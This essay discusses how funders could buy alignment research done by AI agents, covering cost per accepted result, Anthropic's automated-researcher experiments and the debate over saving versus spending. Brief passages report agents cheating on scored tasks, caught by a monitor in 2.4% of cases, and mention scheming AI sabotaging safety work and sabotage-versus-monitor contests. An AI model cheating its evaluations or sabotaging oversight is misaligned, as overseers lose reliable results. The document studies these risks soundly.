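# How funders can prepare for a time when money buys alignment research labor

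## Why money could begin to buy alignment research, and who has it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. It is part of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and protection against misuse. AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations fund alignment research, and until recently most of their money paid for people's time. In 2026, AI systems became able to do some of this research at an hourly price far below a researcher's. That same year, shares in AI companies that their owners had promised to charity rose in value to far more than the field has ever spent. A funder might therefore soon be able to buy alignment research by usage, and would have to decide in advance how to do so.

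### What has held the research back

Much of the daily work in alignment research is a loop. A researcher picks a failure, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false), proposes a training method that might reduce it, trains a model that way and measures the failure again. Checking that the improvement carries over to tests the method was not tuned for, and that the model has not become worse at other things, takes longer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten such failures, including deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten have public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that yield a score. Other parts of alignment research lack such benchmarks. Scalable oversight researchers, for instance, study how people can supervise work that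 is too difficult for them to judge, and it is hard to write a test for that.

A shortage of researchers has limited the pace of alignment research more than a shortage of money has. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Outside the AI companies, the shortage is mostly of senior people. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even where there is money for more, and that an organization that grows quickly can overwhelm its experienced staff. So organizations hire only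 people who need almost no supervision. These are interviewees' impressions, gathered by an organization whose business is training, and are therefore limited evidence.

The figures on junior researchers support the same conclusion, though. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programs in 2026. About 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organizations in 2025, and perhaps 500 more worked in policy and advocacy. These counts miss many academics and Chinese groups. One year's fellows outnumber the organizations' entire staff, and they would need supervision.

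Economists and grantmakers call this limit absorptive capacity, the amount of money an organization or field can spend before extra money stops producing useful work. Doubling the budget of a ten-person laboratory does not double its research output. For the first year, the main result may be a hiring round, which takes the best researchers away from their research.

### Paying for inference in place of a salary

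An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. Running a trained model is called inference, and AI companies meter and price it in tokens, small units of text about the length of a short word. An agent that reads papers, writes code and interprets results uses many tokens, and the bill for them serves roughly as a wage. The agent also needs compute, the processing power used to train models, run them and do experiments, which is measured in chip-hours. "AI labor" here means research done by AI systems that a funder pays for by use instead of through salaries.

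Chen and colleagues give prices for both AI and human research labor. They used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one alignment failure at a time, with five agents working in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up, and passed a check of its code. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and began again. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers the team paid.

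At the human rate of $150 an hour, a funder with $150,000 can buy 1,000 hours of work, or about half a working year of one person. At $4 an hour, the same money buys 37,500 agent-hours, but that price excludes the chips that run the experiments. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, from April 2026, nine agents worked a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the chips. At that rate, the funder gets about 6,800 agent-hours. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but seven agent-hours for the price of one human hour is a safer estimate than nearly forty.

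How the money can be spent may matter more than the hourly price. An organization that spends $150,000 on a salary has to find someone, wait for them to leave their present job, supervise them, and either keep paying them after the grant ends or let them go. It could instead spend the money on inference, running 140 agents from Friday evening to Sunday evening, and stop there if the results are poor. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

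Agents did only part of a researcher's job in these experiments. People chose the failures and decided how to score them, and the agents then searched for methods that raised the score. This division of work helps reconcile two seemingly opposed findings. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which looked at the creation of benchmarks, found that humans still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. Agents seem to need a fair amount of help getting a problem to the point where it has a good score, but little help after that. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing methods to designing evaluations.

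Cheap research could do harm on problems where no good score exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on such problems would contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Agents share weights, training processes and data, so many of them may make the same mistake, and human reviewers may not know to look for it. The interviews by MATS Research describe a similar problem on a smaller scale. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. AI labor could therefore end the shortage of research labor while leaving the shortage of good judgment unchanged or worse.

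### The gap between the money and its uses

In spring 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, estimated that almost $100 billion was potentially available for AI safety philanthropy at the valuations of the time, most of it from Anthropic shares, while safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year. He added that another reasonable person put the available sum at about $40 billion, and that the two of them had not worked through the disagreement. He thought that good opportunities remained, but that they were already several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the marginal dollar.

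From this he concluded that there was around thirty times more money than AI safety organizations could spend. The multiple depends heavily on investment returns. Eight years of spending at $1 billion a year comes to $8 billion, but he counted it as only about $2 billion in present value. That is correct if savings double every year, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on for eight terms is almost exactly 2. Without that growth, $100 billion is about twelve times what the nonprofits would use over those eight years, and $40 billion is five times. He also expected annual spending to reach about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell, and at that rate $40 billion would last twenty years. There is more money than the nonprofits could spend under all of these assumptions, but the gap is much smaller under some of them.

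Stein-Perlman saw one near-term use that might absorb almost unlimited money, which was buying inference for safety work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do most AI research and so capabilities rise very fast. He called this very uncertain. He wrote that even if AI labor turns out to be important, philanthropists would not necessarily be able to spend $10 billion or more on it well.

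### Fortunes on paper

The valuations behind his estimate are already out of date. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, in the largest initial public offering on record. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and similar securities, and $1.1 trillion without them. Investors paid $107 billion in the public sale and a private one alongside it, and nearly all of that went to the company for its business. The money for philanthropy would come from shares that people already held. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL reported as a $112 billion commitment at the sale price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have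 made the same pledge worth about $21 billion.

Anthropic itself has promised to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That stake is worth $55 billion or $75 billion, depending on which of the two valuations is used. Together with the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations, this brings the portion of Anthropic's shares meant for public purposes to about 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those shares are worth between $220 billion and $300 billion.

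Very little of this is cash. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the flotation. At $83 a share, that comes to about $1.9 billion before tax, some of which may belong to the fifth of their wealth that they are keeping. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of the rest depends on the share price. On the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% above the sale price, which added about $19 billion to the value of the founders' pledge. That gain was about nineteen times what safety nonprofits used in a year when Stein-Perlman wrote, and a bad month in the market could erase it.

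The other great fortune belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of December 1, 2026, which used a new tax filing to value the foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The stake consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of what it owned at the end of the year. It has since promised at least $1 billion within a year, on top of an earlier commitment of $25 billion. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation gave no time frame for the $25 billion.

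No one knows how quickly pledges will turn into grants. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, expected hundreds of billions of dollars in new philanthropic capital to become liquid soon. A reply in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that her estimates assume donors give away about 10% a year, while the rich gave 1% or 1.5% in earlier waves of new wealth, even when others urged them to give more. The founders' $112 billion would yield $11 billion a year at the rate she assumes, but only $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion at the earlier rate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, thinks the sense of peril around AI should push these donors to move faster, though he also finds that few technology executives have ever given away their entire fortunes.

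Most of the money is not earmarked for safety. Fortune presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. Anthropic's example of what its fund might address is the effect of AI on jobs. Health research is a major priority at the OpenAI Foundation, and the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of four areas within a single program, alongside pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Antipoverty, global health and animal welfare groups also have strong cases for funding, and they are preparing for the same donors.

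How much the founders will give to AI safety is very uncertain. If they give away 1.5% of their wealth a year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field receives about $170 million a year, well under a fifth of what its nonprofits were already using. If they give 10% a year and half goes to safety, the field receives $5.6 billion a year. Alignment research would get only part of either amount.

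### Four proposals, and a foundation with $1 billion

People who expect the larger sums have proposed four ways to prepare. The first is to save capital and spend most of it once AI systems can do the work of human researchers. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss this idea in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, and Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that donors should spend far more of it sooner. The second is to secure compute early, through contracts for chips or access to models, in case demand makes both scarce or expensive. The third is to prepare evaluations and projects so that agents have well-specified problems to work on when they become good enough. The fourth is to fund organizations that can use large compute grants, because somebody has to run the agents and judge what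 they produce.

A hypothetical foundation has $1 billion to spend on alignment research. Unlike most of the donors above, it holds the whole sum in assets it can sell within days. It has a handful of grantmakers and no researchers, gives $50 million a year to safety nonprofits, owns no chips, and buys access to AI models at the public price. Its capital roughly equals one year's spending by all AI safety nonprofits. At $150 an hour, the money would pay about 3,300 researchers for a year, but that is more than five times the number who worked at technical safety organizations in 2025, and the foundation could not find that many to hire. At $22 an hour, it would keep about 5,200 AI agents running day and night for a year, though the foundation does not yet know what it would ask them to do.

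## Checking how much alignment research a dollar of AI labor buys

The price per accepted result is a better measure of what the foundation would get for its money than an hourly price of $4 or $22, because most of what agents try does not work. An accepted result is a finding that a competent reviewer has checked and would let other researchers build on. The foundation can estimate the price per result from a pilot and compare it with what people would charge for the same finding.

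### The price of one accepted result

Call one attempt by an agent at one problem a run. Each run uses inference, compute for its experiments, and the time of whoever checks the outcome. Failed runs cost money too, so the funder divides the cost of a run by the share of runs that succeed:

cost per accepted result = (inference + experiment compute + human review, per run) ÷ (share of runs whose results survive review)

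Suppose a run uses $200 of inference and $300 of chip time, and a researcher paid $150 an hour spends two hours checking it. The total cost per run is $800. If one run in ten passes the check, each passing result costs the funder $8,000 on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the illustrative case | Cost per run | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
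| None | $800 | 10% | $8,000 |
| Inference at half price | $700 | 10% | $7,000 |
| Free inference | $600 | 10% | $6,000 |
| An automatic check discards 80% of runs, all of them bad, before anyone reads them | $560 | 10% | $5,600 |
| Twice as many runs succeed | $800 | 20% | $4,000 |

Halving the price of inference saves only 12.5%, and even free inference would save less than a reliable automatic check would. So at least where people still check every run, funders who expect cheaper tokens to transform alignment research are probably tracking the wrong cost.

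The price can also fall because reviewers accept bad results. Suppose reviewers who are short of time start accepting one in ten of the bad results along with all the good ones. They now pass 19% of runs, and the apparent price drops to about $4,200. The funder has no more good research than before, and nearly half of what it has accepted is wrong. A grantee who reports a falling price should also have someone else re-test a random sample of the accepted results.

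Small pilots give very rough estimates of the cost per result. If each run costs $800 and 2 of 20 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 32%, so a result could cost anywhere from $2,500 to $65,000. With 20 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to $5,300 to $13,000. The larger pilot costs $160,000, which a foundation with $1 billion can easily afford.

The formula leaves out the cost of preparing the problem. If a researcher spends 500 hours building a benchmark, that costs $75,000 at the same wage. This adds $7,500 to the price of each accepted result if there are ten, almost doubling it, but only $75 if there are a thousand.

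### How much faster the work can go

Research that costs little may still take a long time. Suppose people working without AI would spend a share *h* of a project's time on steps that must stay human and sequential, such as choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. If agents do everything else *s* times faster, the project takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of the original time. The speed-up is 1 divided by that fraction, so it cannot exceed 1/*h* however large *s* becomes (Amdahl's law).

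If people must still do a fifth of the work, agents that are ten times faster than people make the project 3.6 times faster. Agents a hundred times faster make it 4.8 times faster, and the speed-up stays below 5 times however fast the agents are. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if people's share of the work is below 10%.

That share falls when people learn to trust agents with more of the judgment, and it may rise when agents produce more than people can read. The limit applies to a single line of work, where each step can't start until the previous one is finished. A funder can run many projects at once, and then the constraint is the number of people available to check them.

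If the foundation spent its usual $50 million a year on runs like those in the illustrative case, it would pay for 62,500 runs and get 6,250 accepted results. Checking the runs at two hours each would take 125,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 62 people. That is a tenth of everyone who worked at a technical AI safety organization in 2025, and many people at those organizations would not be senior enough to check the runs well.

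### What Anthropic's agents achieved

Anthropic's two experiments of 2026 are the most direct evidence on how much of the agents' work holds up when checked. In the first, Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from labels, some of them wrong, that a weaker model produced. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task about which chat replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

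How much the $18,000 bought depends on which results count as accepted. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with scores between 0.62 and 0.93. If a method only has to beat the human score on the original task, the agents produced at least five accepted results, for at most $3,600 each. The researchers then tested two methods on math and coding tasks. The best one worked on both. The other failed on coding because it relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much worse for code. If a method also has to work on both new tasks, the $18,000 bought one known result. Finally, the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the model and could do better, but the $18,000 had not yet bought an improvement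 to a production model. None of these figures includes the researchers' own time.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner) describes much more thorough tests of transfer for the second experiment, on the ten alignment failures. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero overall. The team then tried the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The treated models did better than the untreated model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and in almost all of the conversations. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the original benchmarks, depending on the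 failure. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalize.

Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each use $960 of inference per failure. They produced roughly 150 methods in a run. Having a researcher review each method for two hours would have cost $45,000, almost fifty times as much as the inference. The code checks and scoring were automatic, so people only had to study the leading methods. An AI monitor also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 2.4% of cases.

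For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, as Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy measurements.

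Some of the accepted methods may also have harmed the model's general abilities. The team rejected any method that clearly did so, but its tests were small and could miss a drop of 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but a developer would still want a larger test before adopting a fix for deception that might make the model noticeably worse at doing what users ask.

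The test closest to real use was on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote the training data. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Part of the 65% may be luck, since the team used the same audit to choose the best solution and to report its score. The team also didn't test whether such gains last through further training on other tasks.

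This result is much better than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent searched for a method on the large model itself, while the agents in the earlier experiment found theirs on small models. An outside funder can't repeat this search because it can't train an unreleased Claude. The nearest substitute is a large open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run it. Yueh-Han and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a model of this kind with 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. At $4 per agent-hour, the inference would cost about $8,000, and the chips would probably cost more.

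### A comparison from mathematics, where a computer can do the checking

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with new results on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is a success rate of about 9%, close to the rate in the illustrative case. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 in compute per result. They report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions.

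Those costs are for the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, a result cost between $1,100 and $10,800, and a full solution between $1,700 and $17,000, excluding review. OpenAI has not published what the failures cost. Its earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, also left this out. It put the tokens for its ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. A funder can require its grantees to report their failures too, since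 the price of a result can't be calculated without them.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For these, a reviewer only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. One of the most important papers in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines.

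Checking the other results takes a mathematician's time. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another fourteen. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. A day is not long enough to find most of the errors in 722 manuscripts, so the very low withdrawal rate doesn't show that errors are rare.

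Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but alignment researchers have no equivalent way to verify safety. Their benchmarks measure proxies for safety, which can improve when safety does not. For example, a model that passes a deception benchmark may still deceive people in situations the benchmark doesn't cover. An equally capable agent will therefore tend to need more human review per run in alignment than in formalized mathematics, and reviewers will be less sure that the work they accept is sound.

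### Research without a score

Much alignment research is conceptual and has no proofs or benchmarks. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research writes in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that models are much worse at this work than he would expect from their coding ability. He found their ideas poor in the fields he knows best, including scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers would oppose. The models seemed to him to be giving some answer instead of looking for a good one. He expected them to improve quickly with training on such tasks, but good training tasks are hard to find because graders need the same conceptual understanding.

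This is one expert's impression, probably of models older than those in Anthropic's second experiment. Newer models can clearly have good ideas. The result on the zeta function surprised specialists, and the agents in the second experiment did as well with their own ideas as with those of experienced researchers. But in both cases something outside the model sorted the good ideas from the bad ones. The agents also stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Staying close to the literature is fine for a failure people have studied for years, but much less promising for one nobody has described yet.

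Jan Wehner expects AI to make most areas of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able) ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. He rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average for each area. A higher score means he expects AI to speed up that area sooner.

Two factors have a weight of 2.5 each: feedback, or how easily researchers can tell whether something worked, and whether an area is short of labor, which agents can supply, or of compute, which they cannot. The need for insight has a weight of 1.5 and the length of tasks 1.0. Economic incentive, the risk that scheming AI systems sabotage the work, and the amount of available data have a combined weight of 1.1.

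| Research area | Feedback | Short of labor, not compute | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | | |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control (containing systems that may be hostile) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
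| *Safety average* | 3.43 | 8.07 | 5.21 |
| *Capabilities* | | | |
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and inference | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Algorithms for the main training | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| *Capabilities average* | 7.50 | 4.45 | 6.45 |

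Capabilities research leads safety research by an average of 1.24 points. Removing the factor for scheming, perhaps the most speculative one, reduces the lead to 0.94. The weight on labor would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to eliminate the lead. But if the safety areas had feedback as good as the capabilities areas do, the lead would shrink to 0.06. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that safety researchers will continue to find it harder than capabilities researchers do to tell whether their work has succeeded.

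That assumption is reasonable for alignment theory, but in other areas researchers can change the feedback they get. Wen and colleagues took part of scalable oversight, which Wehner rates at 3.88 for feedback, and turned it into a problem that can be scored automatically. The ten failures in Anthropic's second experiment do not fit well into any of Wehner's safety areas. They are closest to post-training, which he counts as capabilities research and scores higher than every safety area in the table.

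One reader of the forecast objected that feedback in capabilities research will get worse, because once agents can do tasks that take a week, testing whether a new agent is better also takes weeks. Yueh-Han and colleagues, by contrast, expect slower progress on the harder alignment failures than on capabilities, since these failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. Both effects seem plausible, and it is not clear which will be larger.

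The ratings are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the project, skimmed papers from each area, and averaged his own judgments with those of three AI models. His scores rank the areas but don't include dates, so a funder can't tell from them whether safety research would lag by three months or three years. He also left out human bottlenecks, which could change the ranking. Alignment theory, for example, gets a perfect 10 for being short of labor, but if a person has to judge every argument, *h* is large and extra labor from agents adds little speed.

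### What the foundation could buy now

A foundation can already buy training methods that reduce a known failure, if the failure has several independent benchmarks and someone keeps another one hidden for the final test. The inference costs around $1,000 per failure on a small model. Carefully checking the winning method probably costs more, and the foundation would have to pay for that too.

Funders could choose other pilots from Hobbhahn's list of work that could absorb much more spending. He puts monitoring first because it can be set up as a contest in which some agents attempt sabotage, others build monitors to catch them, and each side improves against the other. The share of attempts caught is a usable score. In automated auditing, agents search for situations where a model behaves badly, and researchers can count what they find, though he thinks the existing tools lack realism and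 variety. He expects evaluations of a model's behavioral tendencies to be harder to scale, since someone has to judge whether each scenario is realistic. Apollo was building a product around its monitoring research when he wrote this, so a funder should ask for a measured success rate before relying on his ranking.

Agents can also supply negative results. Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers could use agents to find out how far a research direction gets with a given amount of compute, and which details matter. People seldom publish failed attempts, but agents record them all. The cost formula counts these runs as failures, so if somebody reads the records, the formula somewhat understates what the money buys.

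Money does not yet buy new concepts, or tests for failures that nobody has described. It also does not buy an outside funder much confidence that a method will work on the next frontier model, which only the developer can train. The foundation still depends on a small number of people for these things. AI labor can help them by taking over the well-specified problems, which is what Wen and colleagues wanted from their agents. A researcher who now spends half the week on such problems would have twice as much time for the rest of their work.

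## Choosing how much to save and how much to spend now

The foundation gives safety nonprofits $50 million a year, and it could invest the other $950 million until agents can do more of the research. Will MacAskill thinks large donors should do roughly that. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a grantmaking platform, saw a draft in which he estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund estimates 30% to 50%.

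For the foundation, MacAskill's 5% is $50 million over three years, and Manifund's 30% to 50% is $300 million to $500 million. At its present rate, the foundation would give $150 million over the same period, three times MacAskill's figure and at most half of Manifund's.

Some of the disagreement may be about whose money the percentage applies to. If $100 billion is available for AI safety, as Stein-Perlman estimated, spending 5% of it over three years comes to $1.7 billion a year. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a forum post from mid-2026, estimates that philanthropists are already giving AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion for the year. Manifund's range would require $10 billion to $17 billion a year, six to ten times as much, and existing organizations almost certainly couldn't absorb that by 2029. A single foundation can double or triple its giving without coming near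 the limit of what those organizations can absorb.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Tom Davidson made their argument in a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026, which Forethought described as an informal conversation about early-stage research. They first argue that a philanthropist who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect savings to grow, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because share prices do not yet reflect that transformation. Tenfold growth by the end of 2029 would require returns of about 115% a year, and hundredfold growth about 364%.

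The forum post gets such numbers by assuming that AI companies now make up 4% of global wealth and will make up 60% by the time superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) arrives. An average AI investment would then grow fifteenfold as a share of global wealth. Borrowing to invest and picking better companies might raise that to 400-fold, though the writer calls this number unstable and admits not having justified it. Readers objected that borrowing also raises the risk of losing everything, and that the best investments can't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars.

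The post also pointed to two hedge funds that had recently been growing about fivefold a year, though one reader disputed this. By early August, the trading firm Citadel had bought what was left of one of them, the Situational Awareness fund, at a discount, according to the newsletter *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026). A tenfold return is possible, but a foundation that plans on one is taking a large risk.

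High returns would be much less useful if turning money into research still took as long as it does now. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI labor to remove the hiring limit once it can truly substitute for people. They also expect work that consists mostly of thinking to become cheap relative to everything else as thinking becomes abundant. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions could then find extraordinary bargains for a while.

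For these reasons they think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, while people can still direct what AI researchers work on. They don't treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, as a deadline for spending. During the explosion, a donor could pay for work on interpretability, information security and defenses against biological attack, or on neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October episode with MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, also discusses buying AI labor in that period, as well as how donors might spend money after superintelligence.

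MacAskill and Davidson raise several problems with the argument themselves. New money may crowd out a patient donor's money, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. MacAskill worries most that philanthropy may grow only by learning in the real world, one lesson at a time. If so, no amount of extra thinking would speed it up, and *h* in Amdahl's law would stay large. They also warn that spending too fast can attract grifters and distort a field.

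### Whether saved money would still be useful

Carol N, who writes for Manifund, doubts that donors will still have much influence by the time MacAskill wants them to spend. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even have an aligned AI run a foundation. She replies that waiting until AI is more capable, and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds like letting AI take over. The donor would already need most of what the program is supposed to produce before they could trust an AI system with the whole program.

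The objection is weaker against more modest uses of AI labor. A funder who buys thousands of runs on a well-specified problem and has people and independent tests check the results doesn't need to trust any agent much. Carol N also favors this approach. She thinks AI can already do many tasks, and that donors should scale up its use while people still have some control over it. The experiments at Anthropic support her on this point.

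Zvi Mowshowitz has a more extreme view and calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage quoted by a commenter on Manifund's post. He argues that by the time a patient donor spends, everyone may be dead or humanity may have lost control. If things are going well instead, funding will be abundant and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. He adds that investing in AI companies may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

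Mowshowitz's argument works well if the outcome is settled quickly. It doesn't cover the case that MacAskill and Davidson care about most, in which AI systems do most research for many months while the outcome is still undecided. Saved money could be worth a great deal during those months. Nobody knows whether such a period will occur or how long it would last.

Carol N traces part of this dispute to different aims. Mowshowitz worries mostly about survival. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, some futures are vastly better than others, so steering toward the best may be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who shares MacAskill's view can expect plenty of useful things to fund late in the intelligence explosion, and so has less reason to spend quickly.

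The foundation funds only alignment research, so it can't count later opportunities in other causes as a reason to save. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses which challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence, and which ones arise early or can only be addressed early. Alignment can't be left to aligned superintelligence, because the research is meant to produce it. Waiting is therefore considerably less attractive for the foundation than for a donor with MacAskill's range of interests.

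### A break-even test

The arguments so far concern four quantities, which a funder can multiply. Saving a dollar beats spending it now if

investment growth × research gained per dollar × relative value of an extra dollar × chance the money is still usable in time > 1

Investment growth is the saved dollar's later value divided by its value today. Research gained per dollar is how much checked research a dollar buys later compared with now. The relative value of an extra dollar accounts for what other donors have done in the meantime, because the same amount of research is worth less if they have already paid for the most important projects. The last term is the probability that the funder can still spend the money before the outcome is settled.

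Manifund's main objection to saving is that other donors will have much more to give later, so a donor who waits will provide a smaller share of the total. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. Another $100 billion a year from other donors is not yet available, but nearly all of it is invested in AI, and it also grows tenfold while the donor waits. The donor then gives $10 billion in a year when others give $1 trillion, or about 1% of the total.

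If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all giving, waiting has reduced that impact by a factor of 50, because the donor's share has fallen from one half to one hundredth. Total giving has risen 500-fold, so each dollar has 1/500 of its earlier impact, and the donor's tenfold return makes up for only a factor of 10. For waiting to match giving earlier, later dollars must therefore have 50 times as much impact as the donor's share alone would suggest. If there is also a 30% chance that the money comes too late, they must have about 71 times as much.

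This result doesn't depend on investment returns. If nobody's money grew, the donor's share would still fall from one half to about one hundredth, because the $100 billion a year arrives anyway. A patient donor's money grows relative to other donors' only if it earns higher returns than theirs, and most of the other donors already own AI stocks.

Treating impact as proportional to share of funding fits Stein-Perlman's estimate that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the marginal dollar, but he was estimating for a field that is short of people. If AI labor lets funders spend more without running out of researchers, the marginal dollar should lose value more slowly as spending grows. For example, if funding has to quadruple to halve the marginal dollar's value, a 500-fold increase divides that value by about 22, and later dollars need to do only about 2.2 times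 better to make up for the dilution.

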